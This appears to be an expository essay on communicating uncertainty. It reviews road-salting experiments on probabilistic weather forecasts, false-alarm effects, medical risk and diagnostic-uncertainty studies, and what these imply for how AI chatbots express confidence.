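A company that keeps a town's roads free of ice might pay $1,000 for each night of salting and a $6,000 penalty if the roads freeze unsalted. It should salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. If the penalty were $2,500, it should salt when the chance exceeds 40%.

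Now take 100 nights, half with a 10% chance of freezing and half with a 30% chance. A forecast of the likelier outcome would be "no freeze" every night, which gives the company no way to tell the nights apart. With the probabilities, it can salt on just the riskier 50. The expected costs are:

| Policy | Penalty of $6,000 | Penalty of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never salt | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Salt every night | $100,000 | $100,000 |
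| Salt on the 30% nights only | $80,000 | $62,500 |

Forecasters could instead issue a warning whenever the chance exceeds 17%. That would suit a company facing the $6,000 penalty, but one facing the $2,500 penalty would pay $12,500 more by obeying the warnings than by ignoring them. A probability lets each user apply their own threshold instead of relying on the one built into a yes-or-no warning.

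### Salting roads in the laboratory

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, tested whether ordinary people can do this. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her student Jared LeClerc developed the road-salting task further. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) gave 304 students the $1,000 cost and the $6,000 penalty and had them manage the roads for 120 simulated nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast, rated their trust in it, decided whether to salt and then learned the actual temperature. They earned real money if they finished with enough of their budget.

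One group saw only the forecast, such as "35°F". Another also got advice to salt or not, based on the 17% rule. A third saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". For half the nights the forecasts missed the actual temperature by 3.3°F on average, and for the other half by 6.5°F. The table shows how far the expected cost of participants' decisions exceeded the lowest possible cost, for the 150 people who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

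| Added to the temperature | Excess cost per night, accurate forecasts | Excess cost per night, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both kinds of probability produced significantly better decisions and more trust than the temperature alone. Participants with probabilities were also better at telling nights that called for salt from nights that did not. They salted on 77% of nights above the 17% threshold and 16% of nights below it, a gap of 61 points. The groups without probabilities salted on 70% and 26%, a gap of 44 points.

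Even with better decisions, every group did worse than if it had salted every night, because people gambled on cold nights too often. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, only $76 more than the best possible policy for the accurate forecasts. Seeing the percentage even led people to gamble more when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold, between 17% and 23%. They left the roads unsalted on 65% of those nights, compared with 51% for people who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance looks small to someone who hasn't worked out the cost-loss ratio, and hardly any participants reported working it out.

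#### What happened when the forecasts were poor

Larger forecast errors raised costs in every group, by about $250 a night for people given probabilities and about $360 for the rest. LeClerc concludes that probabilities reduced the effect of error on decisions. But the excess cost rose by almost the same proportion in all four groups, to between 3.6 and 3.9 times its earlier level.

More convincing evidence comes from 22 forecasts for which salting was the right choice in both the accurate and the inaccurate set. When the forecasts got worse, people with probabilities salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while people without them salted less often (58%, down from 63%). Greater uncertainty about the temperature had raised the chance of freezing, and only people with probabilities could see the increase, so they may have salted more for that reason rather than because they forgave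 the errors.

Trust fell when the forecasts got worse, and it did not fall significantly less among people given probabilities. Those people did trust the forecasts more overall, but this is a narrower finding than LeClerc's claim that uncertainty estimates are "a sort of insulation against distrust". Among the 134 people who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, probabilities improved neither decisions nor trust. Trust in the accurate forecasts was 2.36 when they came second, compared with 2.86 when they came first. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similarly lasting loss of trust after an AI had been confidently wrong.

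The extra trust was warranted as far as the experiment can show, because the probabilities helped people decide and matched how often it froze. But no group saw unreliable probabilities, so nobody knows whether participants would have noticed and trusted them less.

#### Doubt that people add for themselves

People understand that a forecast is uncertain even when it gives only a single figure. Joslyn and Savelli's 2010 research found this, as LeClerc reports, and so did an earlier national survey of Americans by Morss and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2008). In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Joslyn explains that a forecast high of 53°F is the middle of a range, perhaps 49°F to 56°F.

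Participants in the salting task showed this doubt. Among those who described deciding by temperature, the most common cut-off was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they must have allowed for some error. But people who add the same margin every night are in effect supplying their own disclaimer. They know that any forecast may be off, but they need the probability to tell on which nights the danger is greater.

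### False alarms

The advice in LeClerc's experiment was the best available under the 17% rule, yet it didn't significantly improve decisions or trust. In a second experiment, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice or its long-run benefits didn't help either. The low threshold may have been the problem. With the accurate forecasts, 25 of the 42 recommendations to salt preceded a night without frost, and participants followed the advice for only three nights on average before going against it.

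LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would make people trust such advice more. They kept the cost of salting at $1,000 but lowered the penalty to $5,000, which put the best threshold at 20%. A computer program then advised different groups to salt at different chances of freezing. Some participants also saw the probability itself. The road froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The results below cover 315 or so of the 354 participants whose data they analysed, the rest having seen no advice:

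| Advice to salt starts at | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost per night of obeying | Trust, advice alone (1–6) | Trust, advice and probability (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $963 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $920 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $963 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,138 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Averaged across participants who saw probabilities and those who didn't, trust rose as false alarms became rarer. It was highest for the program that missed 11 of the 18 freezes and cost the most to follow. That program's advice to salt was more reliable, since the road froze 47% of the time after it, compared with 32% for the most cautious program. But the road also froze on 11 of the 45 nights when it advised against salting, whereas the most cautious program never missed a freeze. When a program warns less often, each warning can become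 more credible, but relying on the program when it gives no warning can become more dangerous. A developer who makes a chatbot hedge less often faces the same trade-off.

Adding the probability was more effective than adjusting the threshold. At the 20% setting, it lowered the expected cost of participants' decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night and made them follow the advice more. The increase in trust was significant across all four settings, but only marginally significant at 20%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or compliance. However, the range of false-alarm rates was narrow. More than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms in every group, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a program that rarely gave false alarms.

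Tornadoes are far more dangerous. Between 1986 and 2004, the share of American tornadoes that came with a warning rose from 25% to 75%, but getting people to respond is harder. LeClerc cites a field study of warnings from 2009 to 2011 in which people inside the warned area were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. False alarms may be part of the reason. UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which cites two field studies of tornado warnings, concludes that a high share of false alarms makes warnings less effective over time and that openness from the agencies can help maintain trust.

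Research on hurricanes is less discouraging. Some residents cite earlier false alarms as a reason to stay, but according to another study that LeClerc cites, most people who have evacuated unnecessarily will evacuate again. In field studies like these, it is also hard to tell whether people stayed because they distrusted the warning or because of practical obstacles, such as having nowhere to go.

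The wider literature supports the salting experiments' findings, at least on decisions. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022) is a systematic review that Ripberger and colleagues update as new studies appear. They conclude that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. In February 2026 the UK's Met Office reached a similar conclusion from 25 years of research, according to *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026), from WMO, the UN's weather agency.

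### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI usually hedges with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which a user can't compare with a threshold of 17%, so the user can't apply the cost-loss rule to decide whether to check the answer. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gets 60% of questions right, 57% of its hedged answers and 33% of its plain ones were wrong. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always catches an error. If acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, the threshold is 50%, so the user should check only the hedged answers. If it would waste two hours, the threshold is about 8%, so the user should check every answer.

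The hedge should change whether people check an answer only when the error rate they will tolerate lies between the rates for hedged and unhedged answers. For a question about medicines, where a mistake can be vastly worse than the effort of checking, a careful user of this chatbot would have to check the unhedged answers too. A reliable percentage on each answer would be more useful, because the user could identify the few that are safe enough to accept.

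A percentage from a chatbot would need a clearer definition than a rain forecast does. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that an antidepressant carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have them, but many patients expected problems in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. If a chatbot gives a long answer and adds "80% sure", a user could take this to mean that 80% of its statements are true, or that the whole answer has an 80% chance of being right.

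A chatbot's stated confidence is also harder to check because it answers so many kinds of question. Participants in the salting task made one kind of decision repeatedly with fixed costs, and a rain forecaster's record covers similar days. A chatbot may get a question about tax just after one about a rash. Suppose it says it is "80% sure" of 100 health answers and 100 legal answers, and 95 of the health answers and 65 of the legal answers are right. Its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy, but is 15 points too low for health and 15 points too high for law. To judge the figure properly, a user would need to see the chatbot's record on the subject they are asking about.

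LeClerc's participants also learned the temperature after every decision, while people who ask a chatbot about their health may never find out whether it was right. More importantly, LeClerc made the probabilities match the outcomes. A language model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy, as Kumaran's tests showed when Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 almost every time. If unreliable percentages raised trust as much as LeClerc's reliable ones did, the result would be blanket trust. The salting experiments therefore support putting numbers on AI answers only where somebody has checked those numbers against outcomes.

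A good record might not be enough to earn people's trust, either. Meteorological Technology International reports a Met Office study in which about 78% of people rated physics-based models as accurate for daily and severe weather, but only about 45% said the same of AI-generated forecasts. These AI systems are weather models, not chatbots, but the gap suggests that people's expectations of a forecast depend partly on what produced it.

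Finally, a forecaster who gives a probability is still giving information, unlike one who abstains. Where it normally rains one day in ten, a 50% chance of rain means five times the usual risk, though it may sound like "I don't know". The chance of freezing in LeClerc's first experiment ranged from 10% to 51%, so a system that withheld every prediction it was less than 95% sure of would have given the road manager no prediction on any night. With no information about individual nights, the manager's best policy would have been to salt every time, at $1,000 a night. With the probabilities from the accurate forecasts, the best policy cost $924 a night.

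## What medical communication shows about admitting uncertainty

A doctor can be unsure whether a treatment will help or harm, how good the evidence about it is, and what is wrong with the patient, whereas a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is unsure only whether it will rain.

### Chance, evidence and diagnosis

Suppose a doctor prescribes a headache drug that makes five patients in 100 feel sick. Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular patient will be one of the five. The doctor can express this risk most clearly by stating a number and what it counts, such as five patients in 100.

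The risk figure a patient hears may itself be uncertain. If it comes from one small trial, the true rate might be anywhere from 2 to 12 in 100. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, call this ambiguity and distinguish it from ordinary risk. The patient needs the range and the reason for it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, add that a range conveys uncertainty about the number, while a caveat such as "this comes from one small trial" conveys uncertainty about the evidence behind it.

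The doctor may also be wrong about what causes the headaches. Here the patient needs to know which causes the doctor is considering, which dangerous ones the doctor has ruled out, and which new symptoms should prompt another visit.

"I'm not sure" could refer to different kinds of uncertainty, and each calls for a different response. A scan might settle the diagnosis and a larger trial might narrow the range of an estimate, but neither will show in advance which patients will feel sick. From a chatbot, "I'm not sure" could also mean that medicine has a firm answer but the model lacks it.

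### How people read "common" and "rare"

Drug leaflets in Europe have long described the chance of side effects with a fixed set of words. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten trials in which some participants read a leaflet with these words and others read one with numbers. Participants then estimated how likely each side effect was:

| Word | Official meaning | Extra estimated risk with the word instead of a number |
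|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10 points |

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, patients took "common" to mean 34.2% and its numerical equivalent to mean 8.1%. For "rare", the figures were 18.0% and 2.1%. Since 2.1% is still more than 20 times the official ceiling for "rare", numbers reduced the error without removing it.

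The misreading also affects how willing people say they are to take the drug. Participants who saw numbers were more willing, by 1.45 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was very common and by 0.39 points when it was rare.

Printing the word and the number together helps less than one might expect. In a 339-person trial that Yang and colleagues cite, adding a word to a number raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, though only four of the increases were significant. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, a survey of 1,003 adults in England, tested the combined descriptions that the European Commission recommends and found that 45% of people thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them.

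### Ranges and bare statements of doubt

For doubt about a figure, the main evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, who ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In the first, some participants read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. One group saw only this figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature. The average ratings across all three topics were:

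| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement significantly lowered both kinds of trust, but the range did not significantly lower either. Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments and measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. Verbal statements lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21, while ranges lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03.

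Readers given the verbal statement had to guess how large the doubt was, and they seem to have overestimated it. The range showed that the true figure was probably within 5% of the estimate.

Readers paid little attention to the values in the ranges, which weakens the case that ranges produce warranted trust. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. In the third, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The real fall could have been nearly twice as large or close to nothing, yet people trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range. Trust did fall significantly when the researchers wrote the same range as "±99,000", although readers who were using the information should have reacted the same way to both formats.

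Two of the experiments also measured something close to trust in an advisor's remaining answers. Participants read a news article that gave one or two official figures, with or without a sign of uncertainty, and then rated how far they trusted government statistics in general. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the admission did not clearly raise or lower general trust in other official figures. However, participants did not have to accept or reject any other particular figure.

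Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Giving the 3.9% unemployment rate a range of 3.7% to 4.1% did not significantly change trust in the figure or the statisticians. The verbal version only added the word "estimated", so the experiment did not test the kind of statement that had lowered trust in the online experiments.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a medical statistic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, whereas saying the number was uncertain without giving a range could lower both.

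These averages may combine opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as signs of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as signs of dishonesty and incompetence.

### What happens when a doctor is unsure of the diagnosis

*Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000) analysed recordings of 216 patients' visits to an American clinic and found that doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of them. British guidance tells doctors to explain when they are uncertain about a diagnosis, but some hold back because they fear losing the patient's confidence. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, one doctor saw no point in telling a patient that a clear scan might be a false negative, because "that confidence goes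 on to your patients."

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 studies, including two that compare ways of expressing doubt. In the first, Ogden and colleagues (2002) gave questionnaires to 66 family doctors and 550 patients in the south-east of England. Respondents rated how 14 signs of uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence. Six were spoken, such as "I don't know", and eight were actions, such as looking something up.

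Patients thought that hearing a doctor voice doubt would damage their confidence, more than the doctors expected. They saw looking something up in a book or on a computer as harmless or even helpful, perhaps because the doctor is already addressing the gap in knowledge. Asking a nurse, however, counted against the doctor. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, another review, points out the study's main weakness, which is that people were speculating about how they would react.

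Bhise and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 71 American parents, who read about a child with three weeks of abdominal pain. The doctor said "not sure", listed several diseases that could be responsible, or named the most likely one. Parents who read "not sure" trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow instructions. Parents who read the list and parents who read the most likely diagnosis responded similarly to each other.

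With about 24 parents per version, the size of these differences is uncertain. Their cause is also unclear. A list of diseases tells parents something about the child's condition and shows that the doctor knows some medicine, so the extra information may have raised the ratings more than the gentler wording did.

*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable response. Each of the 111 British participants watched two videos of the same consultation, about either headaches or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty in several direct and indirect ways in one video and expressed none in the other.

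An estimated 64% of people would prefer the more uncertain doctor, even though the video of that doctor raised worry by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust was 0.17 points higher and perceived competence 0.35 points higher, but neither difference was significant. The margins of error exclude a drop in trust of more than about a third of a point. The participants were older and better educated than the British public, and about three-quarters had a degree. They also saw both videos before choosing, so they knew what the confident doctor had left out, which real patients seldom know.

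Observational studies are just as mixed. Epstein and colleagues (2007) surveyed 4,746 patients of 100 American doctors and found no link between a doctor's readiness to say "I don't know" and patients' ratings. In a Swiss study, only male patients of female doctors were less satisfied when their doctor expressed uncertainty. A doctor's sex does not indicate whether an admission is a sign of incompetence, so that loss of satisfaction was unwarranted.

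None of these studies measured reliance on the doctor's other statements. Suppose a doctor admits being unsure about a rash but says firmly that a blood-pressure tablet is safe. A useful experiment would record whether the doubt about the rash changes how many patients take the tablet, and would include some firm statements that are wrong. Bhise and colleagues came closest by asking whether patients intended to follow the doctor's instructions, but greater adherence is an improvement only if the instructions are good. Their result is evidence about how to keep a patient's trust, not about whether that trust is warranted.

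### Trust and acceptance during the pandemic

Batteux and colleagues tested what happens when later evidence contradicts an official. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that some things might still be unknown. Both groups then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

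Before the contradiction, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, trust was 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had heard the confident announcement. Willingness also fell more in that group, although the resulting gap between the groups was only marginally significant. The pattern matches the studies of witnesses and simulated AI in which confident errors did the most damage.

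The experiment can't show which part of the wording protected trust, because the announcements differed in more than the range. The confident one also promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one said "hopefully". The cautious official was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. Some leniency is reasonable towards a speaker who had warned that the data were limited, but an official who attached the same warning to every announcement might get the same leniency without deserving it.

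In that experiment, trust and willingness fell together, but they can also move in opposite directions. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

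The openness looks like a success if only trust is measured and a failure if only acceptance is, but neither measure shows whether people made better judgments about the vaccine. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why vaccination may be worthwhile. Disclosing a known drawback also differs from admitting ignorance, because it gives people a fact to weigh.

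Overstating doubt, however, can reduce trust. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its information on vaccines and autism. The old text said there was no link, while the new one emphasised that a link could not be ruled out, although the scientific evidence was fairly clear. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) compared the two texts in a study of nearly 3,000 Americans (University of Copenhagen, *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism*, 2026). Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

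The lower willingness was unwarranted, because only the wording had changed. The lower trust in the CDC was better justified, since the new text misrepresented the evidence. But participants who believed the doubts expressed in it may have lost trust for the wrong reason. A chatbot that hedges on well-established facts could do similar harm.

### AI medical advice that expresses doubt

People may not notice when a chatbot expresses mild doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated medical chatbots' replies as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. The two styles were sometimes similar. One tentative reply read "probably just eye strain or dehydration", while a firm reply that called heartburn "never dangerous" ended with a disclaimer. Leaflet readers overestimate the danger when they see "rare", and these participants seem to have overlooked the doubt in "probably",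 so verbal expressions of uncertainty can leave readers either too worried or too sure.

Participants were not always willing to follow advice that sounded confident. In some potentially serious cases, such as a child with a high fever, they were significantly less willing to act on a chatbot's reply than its perceived confidence would suggest. They may have weighed the danger separately from the chatbot's tone.

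Clinicians also have trouble judging an AI's suggestions when it doesn't indicate how certain it is. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The researchers plan to display the model's certainty beside each suggestion.

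*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* describes a system that gives each diagnosis a confidence score. The rate at which clinicians overrode the AI fell from 87.6% to 33.3% overall, and to 1.7% for diagnoses with 90% to 99% confidence. The paper presents this as support for calibrated scores, but an override rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show how well clinicians tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Suppose the high scores average 95% and are perfectly calibrated. Five in 100 of those diagnoses are then wrong, and clinicians who override only 1.7 in 100 must accept at least 3.3 of the five. Accepting them could still be sensible if clinicians have no way of spotting the errors.

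People can also explain an AI's uncertainty. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial in which staff told one group of surgical patients that information from AI might be general or uncertain and that clinicians remained responsible for interpreting it. Compared with patients who received only supportive conversation, this group felt less uncertain about AI-related information and trusted the clinical team more.

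Uncertainty fell by 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a conversation. The questions may have closely matched what staff had just explained. The explanation also combined an admission about AI with a promise of human responsibility, so the trial can't separate their effects.

### What carries over to AI and what depends on the doctor

The findings about written words and numbers apply most directly to chatbots, because someone reading a chatbot's reply is in much the same position as the people studied. Leaflet readers had no doctor in front of them, and van der Bles and colleagues' participants knew little about who had produced the statistics. A chatbot that describes a drug's side effects should therefore give their frequency as a number, or as a range when the evidence is thin. It can take these facts about the drug from a reliable source.

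Giving a number for the chatbot's own confidence is riskier. Like the probability in a weather forecast, the number helps only if somebody has checked it against outcomes. Readers in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments trusted a figure about equally whether its range was narrow or very wide, so people using a chatbot might not notice if its ranges were badly wrong.

People probably also lose more trust in an AI advisor after a confident error than after one it made while admitting uncertainty, because Dhuliawala and colleagues found something similar with a simulated AI. But Batteux and colleagues told every participant about the contradicting research, whereas people who ask a chatbot about their health may never learn of an error.

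The advantage of listing possible diagnoses is harder to extend safely to chatbots. A doctor who can name three plausible causes of a child's stomach pain has shown some competence, but a language model can write a fluent list about almost anything, so its list is weaker evidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them spot errors. A list could therefore keep people trusting a chatbot more than they should. It is more useful if each possible cause comes with a symptom the user can check for, such as a fever or a particular pain.

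Other findings depend on who is speaking. Patients know that a doctor has had years of training and can lose a licence. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), many respondents said they trusted professionals because of their medical education and "experience with real-life cases". Knowing this background gives patients a reason to take a doctor's "I'm not sure" as a sign that the case is hard, while a new chatbot user has much less basis for interpreting the same words that way.

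A doctor's involvement can also change how people receive an AI's advice. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, trust averaged 76.9 when a dermatologist supervised the AI's assessment and 65.7 when the AI worked alone. The odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice were about 1.7 times as high with supervision. But the effect of a human source can be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, whether advice seemed to come from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found it and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

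Dahm and colleagues report that older patients with more experience of their doctor tolerated uncertainty better. These patients have had time to see how earlier advice turned out. In the clinic recordings from 2000, open admissions of uncertainty were associated with greater patient satisfaction only when doctors also gave information, spoke positively and treated the patient as a partner. A chatbot can imitate that manner, but doing so is not evidence that its answers are right.

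Doctors and chatbots differ most in what happens after they admit uncertainty. A doctor who can't explain a headache can examine the patient, order a scan or arrange another appointment, and many symptoms become clearer or disappear with time. Doctors also tell patients which changes should bring them back, a practice called safety-netting. A chatbot can give the same instructions, but unless a clinic runs it, nobody may be responsible for checking that the patient followed them.

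Admitting doubt may not be enough to make people seek help. Cox and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to see a doctor again if their symptoms persisted or got worse. The more uncertain video did not significantly raise that likelihood. A chatbot that is unsure about a symptom should therefore tell the user outright if they need a doctor and how soon.
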